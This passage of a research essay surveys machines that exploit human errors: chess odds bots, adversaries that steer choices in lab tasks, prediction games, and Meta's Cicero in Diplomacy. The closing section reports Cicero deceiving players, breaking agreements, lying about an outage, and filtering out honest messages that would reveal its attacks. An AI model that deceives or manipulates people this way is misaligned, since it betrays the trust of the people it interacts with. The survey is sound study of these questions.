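For example, in the trap from the beginning of this account, one reply loses a rook (+5 for the engine) and the other wins a pawn (−1). Suppose L is 10 and the losing reply looks natural, so it gets seven of the first ten visits and the correct reply gets three. If an ordinary search then sends the next 990 visits to the correct reply, the trap's average value falls to about −0.96 and the engine avoids it. Search-contempt keeps sending about seven visits in ten to the losing reply, so the value stays near 3.2 and the engine sets the trap.

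The frozen proportions include two kinds of mistake. In the odds bots, P(s, a) comes from a network that has learned how people reply, so it covers typical human errors. Stopping the search after L visits adds moves that look good only at a shallow depth, which can fool any human or machine that doesn't calculate far enough.

### When searching deeper makes the engine worse

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

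| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

More search normally makes an engine stronger, but here the ordinary version improved only up to 800 positions per move and then lost much of what it had gained. A deep search finds the correct answer to every trap and evaluates each move as if the opponent will play that answer, so all of the engine's moves look about equally hopeless. It then plays much like a conventional engine, which works poorly without a queen. Before search-contempt, the developers had to cap the search at about 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

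This is good evidence that the bots win by expecting mistakes. Both versions searched the same number of positions, and when they searched 20,000, the version that continued to expect mistakes won more than three times as often. Joshi came close to running the test, described earlier, of removing the opponent model and measuring the drop in performance.

No human took part, so the result is not evidence about human psychology. Joshi describes the opponent only as fixed. It may have been a human-like network, since Kaufman says the developers mainly test with those. A fixed program can't become frustrated or tired, so neither could have caused any of the effect.

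A related experiment shows the same problem in a team. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) paired Maia with a Leela network of similar strength to play against a weak version of Stockfish. Whenever the two disagreed, a manager chose between their moves. With a shallow Stockfish as manager, the team scored 0.478 points per game. A much deeper search raised this to only about 0.50, because the manager judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A manager that had learned from the results of the team's own games scored 0.544, although nobody had taught it chess, so accounting for who would play the next moves helped more than searching deeper for the best ones.

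Search-contempt has not fully solved the problem. A very low L can make the engine blunder, so newer versions of the bots split their visits between ordinary search and the frozen replies, with the frozen share growing as the search continues. Mcgowan says the search still "eventually refutes itself" and the engine stops playing for tricks. One possible fix, taken from the program that attacked KataGo, is to have the human-like network run its own small search at each of the opponent's turns, without access to what the engine has already found.

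### Matches against strong players

The bots' results improved as the methods did, though the matches differ in handicap, time control and opponent.

| Opponent | Handicap | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move, later less | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
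| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Lost 14–20 |

Grandmaster David Navara faced a version of the bot that used contempt alone. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, calculated that the bot had scored about 92% in more than 1,100 games without its queenside knight in the month before the match, which implies a rating of 2818. Navara's rating on the site was 2688, so the Elo formula predicts that the bot would score about 68% against him. It scored 30%, even though it ran on better hardware than usual.

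Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games and drawing up five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. He won the first two games so easily that he cut his own thinking time to make the match more even. He lost only after that, once with three minutes plus two seconds a move and once with three minutes plus one second a move. His rules are ordinary advice for anyone who is ahead, and they would probably have helped less if the bot had depended on a deep flaw in human thinking.

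The first network trained for odds games was much harder to beat than Komodo Dragon, another engine, which had won only three and drawn eight of its 21 knight-odds games against grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports the network's score in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Lenderman.

Two more grandmasters then played at knight odds. Awonder Liang played a rapid match in December 2024. Joel Benjamin, who had helped build Deep Blue, played the following month in what the Leela Chess Zero project described as the first such match at classical speed, and lost at least one game. Discussing Liang's match in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) wrote that the bots aim for the best chance of a win or draw against a person "of around the level implied by the handicap."

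Nakamura drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, in which each side has about a minute, and then lost the knight-odds and rook-odds matches. He had expected the larger handicap to help more than it did. During the rook-odds match, he said he was "on tilt", a poker term for playing badly because of frustration. But in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman notes that both of Nakamura's wins came near the end. Frustration could still have caused some of his losses, but his results did not get worse as it built up.

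In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player who won more than they lost over 30 consecutive games against its bot. The bot started without its queen and the human without a knight. At three minutes a game, the bot scored more than 86% against strong players. After 300 games, the organisers allowed an extra second per move, but it still took several days for Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, to win the prize. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, and said practice in bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped a lot. The next best player at that speed, the International Master Felix Xie, scored 25–32. The developers then began a similar challenge with two knights missing, which they expected only a player of about Xiong's strength to win.

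### What a million casual games can show

Most of the bots' games are casual ones against whoever chooses to play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts one bot's results by handicap, time control and the human's rating, and warns that the results probably overstate Leela's strength.

People who win consistently tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who lose find the challenge interesting and continue. The bot replies quickly, and many players speed up to match it even though their clocks don't require it. A commenter adds that people may resign early because the games are unrated and the bot will always play again. One player contributed more than a thousand games, creating a visible spike in one of the graphs. The page's estimates of the bot's rating at each handicap seem too high by perhaps a couple of hundred points.

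Practice against the bot can also change a player's results. One commenter, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first few games at queen odds, slowly worked out how to play, and stopped after about 70 games with a score above 50%. Averages over everyone who tries the bot combine players with different amounts of practice against it.

Some players have found ways to exploit the bot in return. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo had played the queen-odds bot 8,731 times by July 2025, mostly in one-minute games. In one game he posted, he closed the position with his pawns and then made 46 consecutive king moves between the same two squares, while the bot shuffled its pieces until the game was drawn. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the bots assume their opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. This assumption helps them win, but it also means they often accept an early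 draw by repetition, even against a weaker player, when the opening has gone well for the human.

### Worse moves and unfamiliar positions

One argument that the bots exploit psychology comes from how they play. Lichess shows a position in which the bot retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, even though the retreat makes its position worse. Lichess also collects strange pawn structures from the bot's games, such as the "drunken Benko Gambit", and argues that the bot chooses them because people have little experience with them. Sadler notes that the bot often sacrifices pawns when it is already a knight behind.

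These habits don't all depend on a human opponent. Kaufman argues that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against anyone, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, although the difference is one in both cases. But in its games before the Navara match, the bot often made exchanges that left the opponent's remaining pieces with no useful role.

The strange openings have more than one source. Kaufman, a grandmaster, writes the bots' opening book, so some of their first moves reflect his judgement about what works, and only later moves can show what the network learned. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* says that the knight-odds bot, unlike the queen-odds and rook-odds bots, does not avoid standard openings.

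People also disagree about whether the moves are really worse. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, argues that a lost position has no strongest move except the one with the best practical chances. The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that any evaluation function can rank the moves, so one always comes first. Cohen, in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, is closer to Kaufman and thinks the useful question is which move is best for a player of one strength against an opponent of another.

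Kaufman's view fits the theory better at the start of the game. A position without a queen is almost certainly lost against perfect play, and it stays lost after the knight retreat. A perfect opponent would win either way, so the bot loses nothing by playing for human mistakes. Doing so becomes risky once the person has blundered enough to level the game. In one of Joshi's examples from ordinary chess, search-contempt started from a balanced position and chose a losing pawn move that had looked fine after five visits. The developers now have the odds bots search more deeply once their position is no longer lost.

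The bad-looking moves are therefore strong evidence that the bots' play relies on opponents making mistakes, though they are weak evidence that those mistakes are specific to humans. In Joshi's example, the engine was playing a copy of itself, and its trap relied on errors in its own network's initial evaluation.

### How much thinking time helps

The best available figures on thinking time give no sign that the bots rely on errors that further thought cannot correct.

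In Jerusalem, where people had 90 minutes, the rook-odds bot performed like a player rated 2321. In 59 mostly three-minute games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it had won 39, drawn 11 and lost nine, a performance rating of 2909. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the difference at about 600 Elo points and the usual gap between blitz and classical chess at about 500, so time seems to matter slightly more in odds games.

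The two groups of players in this comparison are very different. Most of the Jerusalem players were aged 12 to 23 and were probably better than their ratings, which would make the bot's performance there look too low. The bot also tends to perform better against stronger players, because weaker ones accept the early draws it offers. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, it performed at 2417, 492 points below the blitz figure. The gap, though clearly not small, may therefore be no larger than usual.

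The queen-for-knight challenge gave a similar result. The bot performed more than 100 points better in the faster games than in games with three minutes and an extra second per move. People took more than 70 moves on average to beat it, so the extra second gave them over a minute more in a three-minute game. However, most of the slower games came later, so practice may explain part of the players' improvement.

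Players' accounts support this. Kaufman, at 78, generally loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz and wins with more time. Another regular, who posts as M Ansari, called it "quite easy to beat" with three to ten minutes a game but frustrating with one minute, when the game becomes more about speed than chess. Both know how to win but need time to do it, so their problem is mainly limited calculation and attention, which is the weakest sense in which an engine might exploit psychology. A cognitive bias could also contribute, if people overcome it when they have time to check their first idea.

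### Opponents that are not human

An opponent-swap test would answer more of this question than the matches can. Nobody has published a controlled one for the odds bots, but Kaufman has run many informal comparisons to decide which versions to release. In the discussion of Nakamura's matches, one contributor suggested that the bots' tricks would be much less effective against engines. Kaufman disagreed, saying that at the same handicap the bots scored about the same against a 2500-rated person as against a human-like network that would score evenly with that person in normal chess.

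Two other comparisons fit this. When the developers gave the queen-odds bot a larger network in December 2025, it gained about 50 points against other bots and, in early results, at least as much against people. In Joshi's table, search-contempt's advantage at 800 positions per move is worth about 160 Elo points if the percentages count a draw as half a win. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 against people online, though the online bots may not have used the same settings.

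These comparisons suggest that the bots profit mainly from the moves people choose, and that moods and fatigue add little. But those moves could be specifically human mistakes or mistakes that any player of that strength would make. Testing the bots against a third kind of opponent, equally strong but prone to different mistakes, would help distinguish these explanations. A weakened Stockfish would be suitable because it chooses different moves from humans most of the time.

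Kaufman says that the odds bots are far better than normal engines at beating human-like networks from behind, and still clearly better against traditional engines, though probably by a smaller margin. Elsewhere he calls them "optimized against both strong humans and weak engines". This suggests that much of what the bots learned is a general skill at playing from behind, and that knowing human habits gives them a further advantage. Kaufman gives no figures for that advantage, and he helped make the bots he is judging.

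A direct test would be to train two odds networks from the same starting point, one against Maia and one against a weakened Stockfish of equal strength. Each would then play Maia, the weakened Stockfish, and people. If the Maia-trained network did better than the other against people but not against Stockfish, the difference would measure how much the bots gain from specifically human mistakes.

The bots might be able to exploit individual opponents more than they do now. They learned from the combined habits of many players and have no information about their current opponent. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a bot could study an opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes.

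### The urge to play again

The bots seem to have one psychological effect beyond chess mistakes. Olli Järviniemi, who also built a bot for the card game Goofspiel, found the queen-odds bot addictive. He was rated about 2100 and needed more than 50 very fast games to win one. Each loss seemed to him to come from a single silly error, and he compared the feeling to the near-wins that keep gamblers playing in casinos.

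Other players have described something similar. ArnieChipmunk swore never to play the knight-odds bot again after finally beating it, but returned a few weeks later to play it with a different knight missing. Ansari had played about 1,400 games by December 2025 and won roughly a fifth of them. Cohen, who struggles to win even with two extra rooks, likened the bot to a street hustler and called losing to it humiliating, but still recommended it as a way to improve. These accounts come from people who kept playing, since those who quickly lose interest rarely write about the bot.

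Nobody appears to have designed the bots to keep people playing. They trained against networks that play as many games as the developers ask for, so training could not have rewarded a bot for making its opponent come back. The handicap is a more likely explanation. Someone who starts a queen ahead is winning from the first move, so they were ahead at some point in every game they lose. Against an ordinary engine of the same strength, people would lose as often without ever feeling close to winning. Researchers could test this by giving people opponents that beat them equally often, with and without a handicap, and counting how many games they choose to play.

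## Laboratory experiments in which machines exploit human choices

A chess game involves too many decisions to show exactly which human habits an engine exploits. Laboratory tasks are simpler. People choose repeatedly between a few options with little to calculate, and the researchers know what a person with no exploitable habits would earn. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used three such tasks to test whether a machine could learn to steer people's choices. Like the developers of the odds bots, they trained the machine against a network that imitates people.

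### Learning to steer people

This imitation network was recurrent, meaning it kept a memory of earlier events. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on people's ordinary choices, then froze it. The steering system, or adversary, then learned by trial and error, earning a reward whenever the imitation network did what the researchers wanted.

In two of the three final experiments, the imitation network tracked a real person's play. It no longer made choices, but its memory gave the adversary a running summary of what that person had done and seen.

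In the first task, people chose 100 times between a left and a right square, winning either a cent or nothing each time. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall. The imitation network learned from the choices of 484 people. When the adversary played 157 others, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference.

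The adversary could not give the target more rewards, but it could influence which rewards people found. It placed the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it. In one simulation, it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it, and rewarded the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. Another simulated player tended to try the other square, win nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the player left it.

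People therefore had reason to prefer the target. Suppose someone chooses the target 70 times and finds 20 of its rewards, and chooses the other square 30 times and finds five. For that person, the target was rewarded 29% of the time and the other square 17%.

The second task tested whether people could hold back a habitual response. They saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for nine out of ten, such as an orange circle, but not for the rest, such as a blue triangle. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about the person's responses. The 139 people who saw its order made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but still spread them out, because a cluster might have made people alert. This strategy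 exploits lapses of attention more than mistaken beliefs.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. Dezfouli and colleagues tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. They trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. They tested the selfish one on 209 people and the fair one on 155.

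The selfish adversary earned significantly more than the fair one or a partner that repaid at random. It returned a lot at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned as much as 75% to get them to invest more.

The fair adversary left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the selfish one or the random partner did. If a person invests x units, both players earn the same in that round when

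share returned = 2/3 − 10/(3x)

If the person invests 10 units, repaying a third leaves each player with 20. The adversary returned about 30% for such investments. If the person invests less than 5 units, no repayment can make the earnings equal, because the person has kept more than 15 units and the adversary has received less than 15. The fair adversary therefore also made generous repayments early on, to raise investments enough that it could equalize the earnings. In the opening rounds, an adversary building trust to reach a fair split could look much like one preparing to exploit that trust.

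### How much of this is specifically human?

In the task with two squares, the adversary controlled what each choice would earn, which an ordinary opponent can't do. A chess engine can set a trap, but it can't change the rules so that a good move stops working. The trust game is a closer comparison to chess, because the adversary was one of the players and could do only what a human partner could have done.

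Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the reward from each option and updates the estimate after each result. The algorithm chose the target 73.4% of the time, slightly more often than people did. The weakness is not unique to people, because any learner that judges options by the rewards it finds can go wrong when someone else decides where to put those rewards.

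The tactics, however, depended on the learner. The adversary trained on human choices raised the algorithm's preference for the target to only 55.2%. The adversary trained on the algorithm raised the preference of the network that imitates people to 58.1%, while the adversary trained on that network raised it to 76.4%. Only about a fifth to a third of the effect carried over from one kind of learner to the other. This form of the opponent-swap test suggests that the adversary had learned something about how people in particular respond to rewards, although the researchers ran the swaps in simulation.

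A much simpler program achieved almost the same result with people. Dan and Loewenstein had introduced the two-option task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which invited researchers to compete to bias people's choices as strongly as possible. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They designed it by hand around the single idea that people like regular patterns. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The program mostly hid the other option's rewards on turns when the pattern led people to expect a reward from the target, and left any remaining ones until the end.

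The two versions of this program led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time on average, more than any other entry. These people won about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

This result shows that a developer can exploit people without a neural network, but it does not prove that the pattern attracted them. The program also hid the other option's rewards, which would have misled even someone with no interest in patterns. A version that hid them equally well but rewarded the target at irregular intervals would show how much the pattern contributed. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people liked the predictability, the feeling of control or something else.

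The competition's organisers concluded instead, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, that mathematical models of choice shaped behaviour more successfully than qualitative psychological principles. Their conclusion probably concerns the competition's track for reward schedules fixed in advance, rather than its other track, for programs that responded to each person.

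### Machines that predict the next move

In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two options. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium strategy, choosing at random, only breaks even on average. A program cannot win by calculating further ahead, so if it keeps winning, it must be predicting its opponent's choices.

Machines have exploited human choices in the game of matching pennies since the 1950s. Claude Shannon described a "mind-reading machine" for the game in 1953. D. W. Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, a margin far too large to be luck over that many rounds. Both machines relied on people's tendency to fall into patterns that depend on what has just happened, even when they try to be random.

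*Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a modern penny-matching program. A person guesses whether the program has hidden a treasure on the left or the right. The program assumes that the person is following one of four rules: repeat their own last choice, reverse it, copy the program's last choice, or do the opposite of it. These rules come from a theory about how many steps people reason through, as in "you will expect me to stay on the left, so I should move." The program also assumes that people follow their current rule about 95% of the time and may change rules after a win or a loss. After each round, it updates its estimates of which rule the person is using and how likely they are to change. It then usually hides the treasure on the side it predicts the person won't choose.

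The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers in matches of 150 rounds. If every match had been a coin toss, a result this good would occur about once in 240,000 attempts. Each volunteer also played 150 rounds against a version that chose at random, and that version's average total stayed close to zero. The volunteers did not know that the two versions differed.

This experiment is an almost pure test of removing the opponent model. The people and the game were the same, and only the version that predicted people came out ahead. The result also goes beyond the theorem on biased players, which assumed that people always follow their biases. However, the sample was small, and the volunteers played for virtual coins, so they may not have tried very hard to be unpredictable.

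### When people fight back

People can also turn the tables on a program that exploits them. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, had 194 students each play 300 rounds against one of eight bots. Each bot counted how often the student made certain kinds of moves, predicted the most likely next one and played whatever would beat it. The bots differed in how complicated a pattern they could track:

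| Numbers the bot stored | Example of what it tracked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (two bots) | How often the student repeats a move | Students beat both bots |
| 9 (three bots) | What the student plays after rock | Students beat one and roughly tied with two |
| 27 (three bots) | What the student plays after rock and then paper | All three bots beat the students |

Against the two simplest bots, 39 of 47 students won more rounds than they lost. They could do this only by finding a pattern in how the bot adapted to them, which shows that a bot trying to exploit its opponent risks being exploited itself. Against the two most successful bots, only eight of 46 students avoided losing overall.

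Brockbank and Vul had earlier studied pairs of people playing each other and estimated how much an opponent could gain from each pattern in their play. By those estimates, all eight bots should have won by about 40 to 90 rounds. Their average results ranged from a loss of about 50 rounds to a win of about 50. The estimates predicted the bots' order almost perfectly but greatly overstated their success, because people had shown those patterns when nobody was systematically exploiting them. Dezfouli's adversary also did better against its model of people than against real people, though the gap was smaller.

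In later experiments, reported in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Brockbank and Vul found a similar limit when people tried to exploit a bot. The players noticed simple patterns in the bot's moves but missed complicated ones.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for computer programs, to find short programs that reproduce how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The programs suggest that both learn from past results and predict their opponents' moves, but that the most advanced language models track substantially more about their opponents than people do. A player that does this could exploit patterns that people can't see in their own play. However, the programs do not measure how much the models could win against people.

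### Predicting choices in thousands of games

Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are unusually simple. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied how well a machine could predict people's choices across 2,416 games. In each game, each of two players chose between two options, and their choices together determined what each earned. The 4,900 participants made 93,460 decisions.

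Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what proportion of people would choose each option. They then measured how much of its improvement over random guessing other models could match. Equilibrium theory managed only 22%. A model of a person who thinks one step ahead, dislikes risk and sometimes makes mistakes reached 82%. In models of this kind, the chance of choosing option A over option B is

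probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × (value of A − value of B)))

A person with a high η nearly always picks the option that seems better, while a person with a low η often makes mistakes. If A is worth two units more than B, the person chooses A 98% of the time when η is 2 and 73% when η is 0.5.

The older models used the same η for every game. When Zhu and colleagues let η and the model's other main settings vary between games, the model reached 97%. Much of the improvement came from accounting for people making more mistakes in complicated games. People also took slightly longer and were less certain in games that the researchers' index rated as more complicated, though these correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.24).

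This gives a machine another way to profit from people. It can identify which situations are hard and steer people towards them, without knowing any particular bias. Jansen's endgame programs tried something similar, and the same approach may explain much of what the odds bots do. But nobody in this study used the predictions to win. Participants received no feedback and met a new opponent in every game, so the network learned their first reactions, not how they would respond to an opponent who was exploiting them.

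### A failed attempt to exploit named biases

In a 2026 account of building bots for the card game Goofspiel, Järviniemi describes trying to use well-known biases. Players secretly bid their cards against each other to win a series of prize cards. Järviniemi had already computed an equilibrium strategy, but it won only slightly more than half the time against him, so he looked for one that would exploit him more.

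Many of Järviniemi's early ideas relied on biases, such as people avoiding losses or risks, failing to play randomly, fixing on an initial number, or trying to collect points when they should be maximising their chance of winning. None of the resulting bots did better than equilibrium play. He then modelled a person as someone who attempts the equilibrium calculation but makes noisy errors and misses fine distinctions, and that failed too. About the thirtieth idea worked far better than any of the others. He does not explain what it was, but writes that it "did not look at all like" exploiting cognitive biases.

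The only human opponent was Järviniemi, who had designed the bots and could have guessed their strategies. He also wrote the account in jest for a few readers and later published it as a writing sample in an unrelated experiment. With so many attempts, one bot might have done well partly by luck, though he reports a large improvement.

The account is still a useful warning against assuming that a textbook bias will give an advantage in a game. Loss aversion may affect how people choose between gambles without affecting how an experienced player bids in Goofspiel. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues succeeded with a single named tendency, but they controlled the rewards and needed only an average effect across many people. Tian's program played people as an ordinary opponent, and it estimated each person's habits from their own moves.

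### Believing that the opponent is a machine

In the match records, we couldn't separate the effect of playing a machine from the effect of knowing that it was one. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated them in an auction experiment with 1,395 people. Two players bid in real time for a prize of 100 points. Only the higher bidder won, but both had to pay their final bids. Someone who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 by stopping but only 5 by winning with a bid of 105, so bids can rise above the value of the prize.

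In Ferraz and Houf's experiment, each participant faced another person, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained on the same human data to favour the choices that had turned out well. Some participants were told truthfully what their opponent was, some were told, also truthfully, only that it was one of two types, and some were told nothing. Because people with the same kind of opponent received different descriptions, the researchers could measure the effect of the description alone.

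Learning that the opponent was or might be human raised the typical final price by 6.7 points. Learning that it was or might be an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the price by 8.8 points. The descriptions "an AI" and "AI trained to imitate humans" had no detectable effect. In this experiment, people seem to have reacted to the skill they expected, not just to facing a machine.

The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their bid when they were already ahead. Holding back isn't necessarily a mistake, because these auctions often cost both players money. In other games it could be a mistake, as when Kasparov resigned a game against Deep Blue that he might have drawn.

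The actual opponent also mattered. Each AI lowered the typical price by about 9 points relative to a human opponent. Both players finished with a profit in 5.1% of pairs that included an AI and 14.9% of human pairs. Ferraz and Houf attribute this difference to the AIs' training data, which contained only 28 pairs in which both players profited.

Expectations also affect games with several players. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used a contest in which players try to choose the number closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average. A player who expects everyone else to reason perfectly should choose the lowest number allowed, while one who expects mistakes should choose a higher number. People chose differently against language models than against other people.

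Being known as a machine can put a player at a disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All 2,234 participants were people, but some were labelled as AI on the other players' screens. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled as AI were also slightly less likely to be part of the final deal.

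The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds, and it remained when the instructions said the AI was acting on behalf of a person. Godazgar and colleagues cannot say whether people expected an AI to accept less or thought it deserved less. Either way, a program that bargains with people may do better if they don't know it is a program, so its results under a human-looking name could overstate how well it would do once people knew.

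## Negotiation and bluffing through talk

In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, a label on a screen changed what people offered. A program that can also write messages has many more ways to affect people. The best-studied example is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy.

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. The first to control 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. If nobody does, the score depends on how many centres each player holds. Every turn begins with private messages between pairs of players. Then all players submit orders for their armies and fleets, and the orders take effect simultaneously. An attacking unit usually needs support to push out even a single defending unit, and that support often comes from a neighbouring player. Players therefore spend most of their time asking for help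 and promising it, but their promises are not binding.

Self-play, which produced superhuman poker and Stratego programs, works badly for negotiation with people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that one self-play algorithm was superhuman in two-player versions of the game without messages but did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned habits that did not fit what human allies expect. Cicero therefore needed a model of people just to cooperate with them.

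### How Cicero chose its moves

Cicero's developers had records of about 125,000 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages. They trained a network to predict a person's orders from the board and the conversation. Copying those predictions would have made Cicero easy to trick. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of a player who writes that they are glad Cicero agreed to leave Paris. In the human games, people wrote such things only after a real agreement, so a system that only imitated people might leave Paris even if it had agreed to nothing and the move was a blunder.

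Cicero corrected the predictions with a planning algorithm called piKL. The algorithm assumes that all players want good results but also stay close to normal human behaviour, so each maximises

expected value − λ × distance from the predicted human strategy

The distance is zero when the two strategies match and grows as they diverge. The algorithm works in repeated passes. On each pass it gives every move a weight of

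probability that a person would play it × e^(expected value / λ)

and averages the resulting strategy with those of earlier passes. Suppose people in some position attack their ally 20% of the time, and attacking is worth one unit more than holding back. In a single pass, the predicted chance of an attack is 22% if λ is 10, 40% if λ is 1, and almost 100% if λ is 0.1.

This let Cicero respond to messages without treating them all as true. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce and chose its moves based on the reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw its fleet, and pulled back its own. When England replied that it could not trust France, Cicero predicted an attack, so it sent its fleet against Edinburgh and kept its armies on the coast to defend. When England demanded that France also abandon two territories, Cicero kept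 its armies there because leaving would have made it too vulnerable. Cicero predicted that players would break their word if they gained enough by doing so, without judging whether any message was a lie.

Cicero chose its own orders as a best response to these predictions, with λ at only 0.003. At that setting, it would prefer a move that people would make a hundred times less often than another if the move's expected value was 0.014 higher. Cicero could therefore depart from what its conversations suggested much more readily than it expected other players to.

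### How it wrote its messages

The messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted it to write about particular plans, so they labelled each message in the human games with an intent, meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. They produced the labels with another model, trained on situations in which players seemed to be telling the truth. The language model then learned to write messages that fitted a given intent.

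During a game, the planner supplied the intent. One part was the orders Cicero planned to give that turn. The other was a set of orders for the recipient, which the planner chose by picking the best ones for Cicero from those the recipient might plausibly give. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the language model might write a message asking Italy to support the move. The planner revised the intent whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

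Several filters then checked each draft. Some detected nonsense, and one removed messages that did not fit the intent. Another estimated how all the players would behave after each possible message, and rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move less valuable. If Cicero is about to attack Germany, this filter should block an honest message that reveals the attack, because it would give Germany a chance to defend.

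That last filter matters most for the question of psychology. Carroll and colleagues recommend looking for a path from a system's actions through a person's beliefs to the system's goal, and the filter provides one. The path was narrow, though, because the filter predicted players' orders but not their moods. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero accounted only for how talk would affect the current turn, not how it might change a relationship over the rest of the game.

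### Results in the online league

Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% of the score. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, came second among the 19 who had played at least five, and won a tournament with 21 entrants. These results are strong but not superhuman. Nobody told the players that a program was playing, and no player sent a message during the games suggesting they had noticed.

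Meta says that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. If so, Cicero gained something through talk, but perhaps only by keeping up with its messages. A person with five minutes to negotiate with six other players has to keep some of them waiting. In a later set of games, Cicero sent about 205 messages for each seat it filled, and people sent about 107.

### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

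Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." After reviewing game transcripts, Park, Goldstein and colleagues concluded in *AI Deception* (2023) that Cicero was "an expert liar."

Park and colleagues' main example is a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone invaded it. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Because the agreement with Germany came first, they argue that Cicero had not simply changed its mind. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and when the player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute outage, it claimed to have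 been on the phone with a girlfriend.

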